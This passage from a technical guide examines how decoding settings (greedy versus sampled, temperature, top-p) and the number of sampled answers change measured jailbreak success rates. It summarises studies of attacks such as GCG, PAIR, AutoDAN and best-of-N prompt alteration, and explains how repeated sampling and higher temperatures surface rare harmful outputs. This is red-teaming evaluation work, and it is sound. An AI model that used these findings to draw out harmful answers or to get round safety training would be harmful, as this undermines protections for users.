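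Greedy and sampled outputs can have the same average attack success rate (ASR) but disagree on individual requests. Suppose the probability $p$ that a sampled answer complies is 0.3 on half the requests, where greedy decoding refuses, and 0.7 on the other half, where it complies. Greedy ASR and single-sample ASR are then both 50 percent, but on any given request a sampled answer contradicts the greedy one 30 percent of the time. Greedy decoding may therefore be good enough for estimating the average ASR of a test set, but it can be much less reliable for identifying which requests are dangerous.

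### One answer against fifty

To compare one answer with many, Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT, a judge model designed to produce few false positives, scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5.

Besides GCG, the attacks were REINFORCE-GCG, which adds feedback from a judge to GCG's search; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from handwritten templates; BEAST, a faster search for a suffix; and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Two of the four models had extra protection. One was a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which had extra training to refuse even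 after a compliant opening.

The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer, first with 1 answer and then with 50.

| Model | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61 → 96 | 9 → 27 | 18 → 44 | 37 → 84 | 25 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 → 96 | 21 → 52 | 12 → 36 | 37 → 68 | 32 → 65 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1 → 8 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 5 | 4 → 13 | 3 → 12 |
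| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 1 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 2 → 12 | 12 → 54 | 6 → 37 |

Averaged over all twenty combinations of attack and model, the success rate rises from 17.7 percent with one greedy answer to about 40 percent with fifty sampled answers. The increase varies between combinations, so a fixed multiplier can't convert one rate into the other. Fifty answers raise the rate sixfold for GCG on the deeply aligned Llama 2, but only by about a third for AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 8B, where most requests had already succeeded with the greedy answer.

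The one-answer figures are almost certainly greedy, though Beyer and colleagues don't say so explicitly. They describe their baseline as a single greedy answer generated after the attack has finished its search, and they treat the one-answer figures as that baseline when they later correct for judge errors. Without REINFORCE-GCG, the one-answer figures average 16.5 percent, which is very close to the reported greedy rate of 16.43 percent and well above the sampled rate of 14.07 percent. Excluding it would also leave sixteen combinations with 100 requests each, or 1,600 answers, which matches the number implied by the p-value.

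The table compares one greedy answer with fifty sampled ones, so both the decoding method and the number of answers change. But a single sampled answer succeeded no more often than a greedy one, so the increase must come from the number of answers. Sampling is still necessary because fifty greedy answers to the same prompt would be practically identical. Most of the increase remained after the researchers corrected for false positives.

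### Why two models changed places

Under the GCG attack, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B when one answer is sampled, with an attack success rate of 25 percent versus 32 percent, but less safe when fifty are sampled, at 73 percent versus 65 percent. Beyer and colleagues attribute this reversal to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe outliers.

Sampling more answers can reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable, as an invented example shows. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sampled answer to a request is a successful jailbreak. Suppose model A has 20 requests with $p = 0.9$, 55 with $p = 0.05$ and 25 that never succeed, while model B has 35 with $p = 0.9$, 30 with $p = 0.05$ and 35 that never succeed. Single-sample ASR is about 21 percent for A and 33 percent for B. With fifty answers, a request with $p = 0.05$ succeeds at least once with probability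 0.92, so about 51 of A's 55 such requests now count as successes, and the rates become 71 percent for A and 63 percent for B. The single-sample rate mostly reflects requests that succeed nearly every time, while the fifty-answer rate includes nearly all requests with $p$ above a few percent.

On their own, these four numbers are weak evidence for the reversal in the real data. With 100 requests per model, each gap of 7 or 8 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, treating the two models' results as independent. Another table in the same paper, which compares attack objectives, has GCG results for the same two models with the same 250 search steps. The values differ by up to 14 points, but the order reverses again, from 20 against 37 percent with one answer to 87 against 79 percent with fifty. In that table, the one-answer gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the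 fifty-answer gap still isn't.

REINFORCE-GCG gives better evidence that repetition raises attack success more on Gemma. The two models tie at 37 percent with one answer but are 16 points apart with fifty. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack. Gemma is safer at both counts under BEAST and less safe at both under PAIR. Any claim that one of these models is safer than the other therefore needs to specify the attack and the number of answers.

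### Adding up the harmful continuations

Repeated sampling finds hidden harm by waiting for it to turn up. With an open-weight model, a tester can instead read the token probabilities and add up the harmful part. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call their version of this bounded continuation analysis. The quantity they want is the probability that the first $L$ tokens of an answer to prompt $x$ are harmful:

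$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\ \text{judged harmful}} P(y_{1:L} \mid x)$$

If $L$ covered the whole answer, this would be the per-sample success probability $p$. There are far too many possible continuations to compute it exactly, so Kapoor and colleagues build a small tree of likely ones. At each step they keep the most probable next tokens, stopping once they have covered 99 percent of the probability or kept two tokens. They repeat this for eight tokens, which gives at most $2^8 = 256$ continuations. A language model, Qwen2.5 7B, labels each continuation as harmful or safe, and the score is the total probability of the harmful ones. They assign the probability of every discarded branch to a separate state called unknown.

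In the two-step tree used earlier to explain greedy decoding, the rule of two would keep the openings "Sorry" and "Sure" and drop "First". The score would be 0.315, with 0.435 labelled safe and 0.25 unknown. Adding all the unknown probability to the score gives 0.565, and the true $p$ of 0.515 lies between 0.315 and 0.565. Unlike top-k sampling, this method doesn't rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

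Kapoor and colleagues scored four models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. All four had a greedy ASR of 0 percent on the plain requests, but their scores differed by a factor of about 100. The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the largest score any template produced.

| Model | Greedy ASR, plain requests | Score, plain requests | Requests with any success under 18 templates | Largest score under 18 templates |
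|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

Mistral 7B refused every request under greedy decoding, yet about a fifth of the probability in its answers led to an opening that the judge labelled harmful. The column for any success has the opposite fault to the greedy column, because with so many templates and answers, three of the four models reach 100 percent and can't be distinguished by this rate. Mistral has by far the highest score on plain requests but a lower score than either Qwen model with the templates, so a high score on plain requests doesn't identify the model that is easiest to attack.

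Both limits that keep the tree small affect what the score means. The depth limit of eight tokens allows only a few words, such as "Sure, here is a short guide to". That is rarely enough for usable harmful content, so the judge mostly labels whether the model has begun to comply. Some answers that begin this way turn into refusals or harmless substitutes, and others start with a warning and then do the task, so the depth limit can make the score too high or too low. JailbreakBench's own, stricter judge would label most such fragments safe.

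Discarding branches can only lower the score. If two tokens always cover 99 percent of the probability, the tree keeps at least $0.99^8$, or 92 percent, of the total over eight steps. But where many words would fit, two tokens may cover much less. At 90 percent per step, the tree would keep only 43 percent, and the other 57 percent would be unknown. A score of 0.211 would still be strong evidence of hidden risk, at least as this judge defines it, but a score of 0.002 would be weak evidence of safety unless the unknown share is small. The tree first cuts the rare openings that repeated sampling would eventually find.

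To test whether the score predicts real success, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with each of the 18 templates and sampled 100 full answers to each of the 540 resulting prompts. A different judge, trained for HarmBench, labelled the answers. The rank correlation between score and success rate (1 if both put the prompts in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of choosing a template at random. The association remained after the researchers accounted for some requests and templates being easier than others.

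These correlations are useful, but they leave many individual prompts in the wrong order. This mattered in another of the paper's experiments, which used the score to guide TAP, an automated attack that develops several candidate prompts and discards the weaker ones. Against a small DeepSeek-R1 model, 73.3 percent of the searches contained a working jailbreak, but when the score also picked the final prompt, only 31.7 percent of the picks worked. The validation used prompts with templates, and nobody sampled the plain requests to check that Mistral really gives harmful full answers to about a fifth of them. The score is better for deciding which prompts to sample further than for estimating $p$.

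### Where extra answers stop finding much

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) suggests that about three answers per prompt reveal most of the harm a tester could observe in practice. Luo and Gowda sampled one to five answers per JailbreakBench request from each of four small models: distilgpt2, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Gemma model. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with each extra answer, but by less each time.

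The data can't support so general a number. The gain from one more answer always shrinks, whatever the model. After $N$ answers, the next one adds the average over requests of

$$p_i (1 - p_i)^N$$

which falls as $N$ grows because the easy requests have already succeeded. In the 100-request example used earlier, ASR@N goes from 3.3 percent with one answer to 5.6 with three and 6.4 with five. On a chart that stops at five, the curve seems to be levelling off. By fifty answers it has reached 14.5 percent. Flattening between one and five answers shows that the tester has found most of the requests with a high $p$, and reveals little about those where $p$ is one in fifty or one in a thousand.

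Luo and Gowda's successes were also few. At three answers per prompt, they counted 16 harmful outputs from distilgpt2 and 4 from Gemma, using simple heuristic judges that check for refusals or instruction-like text. They acknowledge that low rates make the estimates unstable. Their result gives some support for collecting three answers per prompt even when a tester can't collect more, because moving from one to three appears to gain a good deal.

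Studies with larger budgets found no such levelling. On plain requests at a temperature of 0.7, Beyer and colleagues drew up to 1,000 answers each:

| Model | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

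For the two models without extra defences, every tenfold increase in the number of answers raised the success rate by 12 to 19 points. Each additional answer contributed far less as the number grew, with the last tenfold increase taking 900 more answers to gain what the first gained with nine. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that success rose steadily with the number of answers, on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks.

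*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) goes further, with 10,000 samples for each of 313 plain requests at a temperature of 1. In a greedy test, every model except the very small Llama 3.2 1B answered at most 5 of the 313 requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high, even though the threshold for harm, a score of 0.75, was stricter than the one Beyer and colleagues used. One Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 samples per request, after which the ranking reversed.

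No number of sampled answers makes the results complete. Sampling three answers per request is enough to find the requests that succeed often, and sampling fifty is enough to find most of those that succeed at least one time in twenty.

### What a greedy test still does well

Greedy results are repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a single run on Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as five runs with different random seeds taken together. They agreed 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. The five runs at temperature 0 were also greedy, so the 98.7 percent shows only that greedy decoding keeps giving the same verdict, which may differ from what sampling would show. Replacing one greedy answer with one sampled answer makes the test noisier and, on the averages above, finds no more harm.

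A greedy test can also put models in roughly the right order when their safety differs widely. The table of results for one and fifty answers allows thirty comparisons between two models under the same attack. In 25 of them, the same model is safer at both counts. Three others involve a tie, and two reverse. The reversals are the GCG case and a difference of a single request between the two defended models under BEAST. In all twenty comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, one greedy answer identifies the safer model. The order of the five attacks on each model never reverses, although the paper's experiment with a different attack objective did produce reversals.

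A greedy test can't measure the risk under repeated attempts. PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B had a greedy ASR of 12 percent but reached 36 percent at fifty answers, and REINFORCE-GCG on the deeply aligned Llama 2 had the same greedy ASR but reached 54 percent with sampling. A greedy ASR of zero is the least informative result, as Kapoor and colleagues' four models show. A harmful greedy answer, by contrast, is direct evidence of a successful jailbreak, and another tester can confirm it. It therefore makes sense to decode every prompt greedily first and then sample more answers to the prompts the model refused, since those results are the uncertain ones.

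### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the systems most people use. Beyer and colleagues also ran BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B and found that sampling again elicited more harm than the greedy baseline for the same amount of computation.

The 2026 work on larger models is consistent with this, but limited. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) includes Llama 3.3 70B in a study of best-of-N attacks, in which each attempt uses a randomly altered prompt. Success was still rising after 100 attempts. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others only rarely, so measuring one answer gives a different result from measuring many. About 3 percent of single attempts on the 70B model succeeded, and 69 percent contained an explicit refusal. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026)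 studied how success grows with the number of samples on models up to OLMo 2 32B. It also attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, but used them to compare ways of judging answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models repeated attempts mathematically, tested only mid-sized open models because larger ones exceeded its computing budget and commercial terms of service forbade the tests.

None of these papers compares one greedy answer with many sampled answers on a current commercial model. Anthropic has published results for such models at 1 and 200 attempts, and success rises steeply between the two, but the attack tool adapts to the model, so the increase can't be attributed to sampling alone. Stronger safety training could also change the comparison. Luo and Gowda argue that it makes one-answer tests less reliable because the remaining harm is rare and irregular. If a model had a $p =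 0.001$ chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, a test that sampled one answer to each of 100 requests would find an average of 0.1 harmful answers. With 1,000 answers per request, about 63 of the 100 requests would produce at least one.

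## Choosing the decoding settings to test

Success rates under sampling depend on the decoding settings, which change the per-sample success probability $p$. The experiments that compared one answer with fifty mostly used a temperature of 0.7 without truncation, and the same models could have given different rates at another temperature. To choose settings, a tester needs to know how each one changes $p$ and which ones the product's users can choose.

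### How temperature and top-p change the chance of compliance

Suppose a model can answer a request in only two ways, with a refusal or with harmful compliance, and it complies with probability $q$ at a temperature of 1. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of compliance is

$$p_\tau = \frac{q^{1/\tau}}{q^{1/\tau} + (1-q)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau$ raises the odds of compliance to the power $1/\tau$. If the probability of compliance at temperature 1, $q$, is 5 percent, the odds are 1 to 19. A temperature of 0.5 squares these odds to 1 to 361, or a probability of about 0.3 percent. A temperature of 2 takes their square root, giving odds of about 1 to 4.4, or a probability of about 19 percent.

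| Compliance at temperature 1 | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.0001% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 19% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 100% | 99.7% | 81% | 100% |

Higher temperatures move every prompt's chance of success toward 50 percent, and lower temperatures move it away from 50 percent, with greedy decoding as the limit when the temperature approaches zero. An attacker would therefore do better with a low temperature if the prompt works 70 percent of the time, and with a high temperature if it works 5 percent of the time.

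Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 removes the 5 percent chance of compliance. The refusal has a probability of 0.95, so the software keeps only the refusal, and repeated attempts will never produce compliance. In the last row, the same rule removes the refusal instead. The 70 percent row doesn't change because neither outcome reaches 0.9 alone.

Temperature and top-p also interact. If the software applies temperature before a top-p of 0.9, a compliant response that starts with a 5 percent probability is never sampled until the temperature reaches about 1.34. Just above that point, the refusal's probability falls below 0.9, and the compliance rate jumps from zero to 10 percent.

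Raising the temperature can leave single-sample ASR almost unchanged while greatly increasing the number of requests that succeed at least once. Suppose that at temperature 1, 80 of 100 requests each have a 0.1 percent chance of compliance and the other 20 have a 95 percent chance. Single-sample ASR is 19.1 percent at temperature 1 and 18.7 percent at temperature 2, because the easy requests lose about as much as the hard ones gain. With 49 answers per request, however, the share with at least one success rises from 24 percent at temperature 1 to 83 percent at temperature 2. With a different mix of requests, single-sample ASR could change too. If all 100 had a 5 percent chance at temperature 1, it would rise to 19 percent at temperature 2.

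Top-p applies at each token, so it can leave in harmful answers that are rare overall but depend on several moderately likely tokens. Suppose compliance requires five token choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.3. The whole sequence has a probability of only 0.24 percent, but top-p 0.9 doesn't remove it, because the alternative at each step has a probability of 0.7, which is below the 0.9 threshold. Top-p does remove rare harmful answers that depend on one very unlikely token.

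Very high temperatures can also make the text incoherent. Suppose the best next token has a probability of 0.9 and 30,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At temperature 2, the best token's probability falls to 1.7 percent. Equal sharing is the worst case, so the drop in a real model would be smaller. But even a modest drop at every step can ruin a long answer. Harmful answers may therefore become rarer at these temperatures, even where the two-outcome formula predicts more of them.

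### Changing only the settings

To find out whether a decoding setting is dangerous in itself, a tester has to keep the number of answers constant. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with two Llama 2 chat models, using 49 answers per request under every setting. They were repeating an earlier study that, by their account, claimed models were more vulnerable under certain decoding settings even when judged on a single answer. They added temperatures of 1.5 and 2 because the original study had stopped at 1.

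Single-sample ASR mostly stayed near 20 percent, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, $k$ and the top-p threshold. Raising $k$ or the top-p threshold has a similar effect to raising the temperature because it lets more unlikely tokens through. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the increase comes from combining varied output with a rule that counts any success among many answers, rather than from the settings alone.

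That conclusion fits the 13-billion-parameter model, whose rate stayed flat at 20 percent, better than the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's single-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature, so higher temperatures seem somewhat more dangerous per answer for that model. The researchers say only that their results partly contradict the earlier claim.

A further run on 160 requests from another benchmark gave a similar pattern. Single-sample ASR changed little between settings, but fewer requests had a success rate of practically zero at higher temperatures. Many of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the run is better evidence about the effect of temperature than about how dangerous the model is.

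The rates for 49 answers are probably too high, because the judge was a small classifier released with the earlier study. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, what appears to be the same classifier counted 80 percent of requests as successes, nearly twice the share in their manual check. High temperatures produce stranger text, which such a classifier may misjudge more often. The likely overcounting weakens the evidence for how steeply the any-success rate rises, but it doesn't explain why the 13-billion-parameter model's average stayed flat.

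### Altered prompts and temperature

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a second check on more models. The researchers made small random changes, such as deleting a few characters, to 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 45 kinds of unsafe request. They made 25 attempts per request, under greedy decoding and at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The table covers the five models in this comparison that come from families with explicit safety training. The columns for altered prompts average the results over six kinds of change.

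| Model | Plain request, greedy | Plain, 0.7 | Plain, 1.0 | Altered, greedy | Altered, 0.7 | Altered, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 38.7% | 44.9% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 23.6% | 34.0% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 71.6% | 77.3% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 69.5% |

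In Vega and colleagues' plain-request results, the greedy column uses one answer per request, while the columns for temperatures 0.7 and 1 appear to count any success among 25 answers. They take the increase across these columns as evidence that a higher temperature is enough to raise the success rate, but the extra answers could also raise it. They describe all three columns as one-answer rates in the table's caption, but write in the text that they sampled 25 answers. The size of the increase also supports 25, since single sampled answers rarely succeed so much more often than greedy ones. The only fair test of temperature here is therefore between 0.7 and 1. All eight models compared had a higher any-success rate at 1, by 1 to 11 points, which agrees with the Llama 2 replication.

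The altered-prompt columns are not directly comparable with the plain ones because, for most kinds of alteration, the researchers required two or three harmful verdicts out of 25 to limit false positives, but only one for a plain request. Comparing the altered-prompt columns with each other shows that temperature made less difference when the prompts varied, and practically none for Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly different prompts can lead to different greedy answers, so an attacker can get some of the variety of sampling by altering the prompt instead.

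Vega and colleagues also tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Under greedy decoding, 34.9 percent of plain requests succeeded, compared with 44.2 percent when they deleted random characters in 25 different ways. Sending the same prompt 25 times to a product that decodes greedily would miss that difference.

The paper's results don't support its suggestion that providers might reduce the risk by not offering greedy decoding. The paper makes this suggestion because altering prompts raised the success rate most under greedy decoding, but that happened because the baseline there had only one answer per request. With altered prompts, the final success rate was higher at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding for seven of the eight models, and practically the same for the eighth.

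### How often the verdict changes between runs

Settings also affect how much a tester can trust a single verdict. For *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 plain requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models. Each model answered every request at four temperatures and with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random draws. A judge labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label.

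| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, the flip rate rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. More seeds would have found more flips, because five answers are too few to catch every request with mixed behaviour. If a model complies with a request 5 percent of the time and otherwise refuses, five answers include both outcomes only about 23 percent of the time. At 1 percent compliance, that falls to about 5 percent.

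Many of the flips involved partial help rather than a switch between refusal and full compliance. Over all 20 answers to a request, 24.9 percent of requests changed label at least once, but the share falls to 11.4 percent if partial help counts as refusal. Copyright requests were far less stable than the rest. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 14 percent of the whole set. Requests about self-harm were almost completely stable. A test set without copyright requests would probably have given lower flip rates.

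Compliance did not rise with the number of flips. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, while the study's label counts imply an average of about 6 percent over all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may have produced less coherent answers that didn't properly address the request, rather than safer behaviour, but the study didn't test this. A tester can't assume that a model's average jailbreak success rate will rise with temperature.

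Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because they make behaviour more stable. Stability helps when someone has to reproduce a failure, but stable behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Lowering the temperature makes a jailbreak prompt that usually works succeed even more often, as the 70 percent row in the two-outcome example shows.

The study's 98.7 percent agreement at temperature 0 also measures only stability, because it compares one greedy run with the majority label of five greedy runs, not with sampled answers. Under sampling, a majority label can also hide compliant answers. If two of five answers comply and three refuse, the majority label is refusal, and a single refusal counts as correct. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. Those are the numbers needed to recover the majority label, not to find a harmful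 minority or estimate its size.

### Why greedy answers are not always repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so five seeds should give the same answer five times. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave character-for-character identical answers for 73.4 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Most of the differences didn't affect the verdict, which flipped for only 9.2 percent of Qwen's requests at temperature 0. At least 9 of those 81 flips occurred because the judge labelled identical answers differently.

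The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The bfloat16 format, which many language models use, can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding a second 1 also gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but the order still affects the result.

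A server usually processes prompts in batches. The batch size can change how the processor divides up its sums, and so can splitting a model across several processors. The token scores then differ slightly between runs. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied for first place, the difference can change which one greedy decoding picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

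Chouldechova and colleagues also got varying outputs when they sampled with $k = 1$, which should be identical to greedy decoding. They traced the variation to the model's output rather than a bug in their own code, and suspected the combination of bfloat16 and a model split across several processors. In one pair of answers, only a few words differed before the texts matched again. For some requests, though, the 49 supposedly identical runs included both successes and failures.

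Researchers who run a model themselves can reduce this variation by keeping the hardware and batch size fixed and switching on the software's deterministic mode. Larsen used batches of 32 and left the deterministic options off, so more of the answers might have been identical under stricter settings. Testers can't control the batches on a hosted service, but they can repeat the greedy test a few times and report how many verdicts changed, to show how repeatable it is. Averaging those repeats won't estimate sampled behaviour, because the variation comes from near-ties rather than from the model's probabilities.

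### Settings that providers allow

Default temperatures differ between products. Nguyen and colleagues used Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models locally and has a default of 0.8. For Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a default of 1 and a range of 0 to 1. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, lists defaults of 0.6 for its Kimi K2 series, 1.0 for K2 thinking models and 0.0 for moonshot-v1 models. A test "at the default temperature" would therefore be greedy on moonshot-v1 and sampled on the others.

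Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. Moonshot AI fixes it for Kimi K2.6, and also fixes top-p at 0.95 and the number of answers per call at one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, warns that support for settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the API had rejected a temperature of 0.1 and would accept only the default of 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users compiled a table that lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Forum posts are weaker evidence than official documentation, although the error message came from the API.

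Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who had worked through the company's migration guide reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that the API returns an error if a program sends non-default values. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says it ignores the values instead. A tester who requests temperature 0 directly from Anthropic would therefore learn that the setting isn't available. Through OpenRouter, the same test would run on sampled answers, and the tester might report them as greedy.

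Defaults can also change without a new model. In 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Release Notes* that the default top-p for all models in its API had moved from 0.999 to 0.99. In the two-outcome example, a model that complies 0.5 percent of the time would keep that chance at the old value, because the refusal's probability of 0.995 is below the threshold. At the new value, refusal alone would meet the threshold, so the software would drop compliance. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer would fall from 99 percent to zero. The effect on a real model would be less clear-cut, because its answers involve many choices. Still, if a report lists only "default settings", the test may be impossible to repeat a year later. Reports should give the model version, the date and, where the provider publishes them, the actual values of the settings.

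### Matching the test to the product

A tester can use the default decoding settings to see what happens to people who never change them, and the permitted range to see what an attacker could achieve by choosing the settings. Who controls the settings determines whether the tester needs one or both of these tests.

#### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can choose any temperature and turn truncation off, so a safety claim about an open-weight model needs to cover both the default settings and a wide range of others. The range should include greedy decoding, because it favours prompts that usually work, and temperatures above 1, because they can reveal rare harm. There is little reason to test temperatures so high that most answers are incoherent. Truncation settings need a separate test because, at temperature 1, a low top-p can hide the outcomes a tester is looking for.

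When many settings are tested, the highest measured success rate tends to overstate that setting's true rate. Suppose that 49 settings all have a true success rate of 20 percent, and that each measured rate has an independent standard error of 4 points. The highest measured rate would average about 29 percent by chance alone. A tester who wants to name the most dangerous setting should draw fresh answers under it before reporting its rate.

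The share of requests that succeed under at least one setting is different from the success rate under the single setting where jailbreaks succeed most often. An attacker who tries one answer under each of 49 settings gets 49 attempts at each request. To show that switching between settings helps, a tester would have to compare that share with the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 answers under one setting that works well for the attacker.

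Testers comparing models must also choose whether to use the same settings for each. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8 with top-k 40 and top-p 0.9, but Qwen3 at 0.6 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Such a comparison can show which model is safer as people are likely to run it, but not whether the difference comes from the model or the settings, and the researchers don't claim that it does. To separate the two, a tester would have to run both models under both sets of settings. Nguyen and colleagues think deterministic decoding can serve as a control but shouldn't be the only test of a model that people normally use with sampling.

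#### An API with adjustable settings

When users can change the settings within limits, a tester should try the default and both ends of the permitted range. For the Claude models on Bedrock that accept a temperature, the default of 1 is also the maximum, so the tester only needs to try the minimum and maximum. Testing one value in between is also useful, because the results above don't establish that success rates rise or fall steadily across the range.

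A company that builds a product on an API with adjustable decoding settings usually fixes those settings, and its customers can't change them. The company should test the settings it uses, because the provider's results at the default settings may not apply. If the product decodes greedily, repeating the same prompt adds almost no information, so the tester should vary the wording instead.

#### An API with fixed settings

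If the provider fixes the temperature, the only setting to test is the one that users get. Kimi K2.6 returns one answer per call, so fifty answers take fifty calls. If the fixed settings use sampling, testers can't measure greedy ASR, so comparing the model with an older one requires sampled results for both. A developer moving from a model that allowed temperature 0 to one that doesn't should sample the old model at its default settings while it is still available. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a change in ASR comes from the new model or from the switch to sampling.

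Reasoning effort may still be adjustable when temperature isn't, and it should be treated like a decoding setting. On GPT-5.2, turning reasoning off apparently makes temperature adjustable. Comparing a greedy run without reasoning to a default run with reasoning would change two things at once, so a difference in success rates couldn't be attributed to either one.

#### A chat application

The provider of a chat application may not disclose the decoding settings, and the application may add hidden instructions or filters that the API lacks. API results therefore can't replace tests of the application, even if both use the same model. The tester has to send prompts through the application, each in a new conversation, and treat the result as a measurement of the whole service on that date.

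Sending the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reliably reveal whether an application samples or decodes greedily. Answers can differ even under greedy decoding, where Qwen 2.5 7B gave varying text for more than 80 percent of requests, and identical refusals may come from a filter that returns a fixed message. Without knowing the temperature, a tester can still estimate how often a user would receive a harmful answer, but can't tell how much of that rate is due to the decoding settings.

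## Estimating the chance of a harmful answer from samples

Under given decoding settings, each prompt has a per-sample success probability $p$, which testers cannot observe directly on most systems. To estimate it, the tester keeps the prompt and settings fixed, draws $M$ answers in separate conversations, has the judge label each one, and counts the $k$ harmful answers. The estimate of $p$ is $k/M$. A second batch of $M$ answers would probably give a different $k$, so the estimate needs an interval.

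Estimating how often a prompt produces a harmful answer requires new answers, sampled after the attack has found the prompt. An attack that searches for a working prompt stops when one succeeds, and that single success is poor evidence of how often the prompt works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered the wording of each harmful request until the model gave a harmful answer. When they sent the successful prompts again, only about 20 percent of the new answers were harmful.

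### An interval for one prompt

The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives an interval that is valid for any $p$ and any number of answers. Its 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes would have only a 5 percent chance. With no successes at all, this means solving $(1-p)^M = 0.05$, which gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

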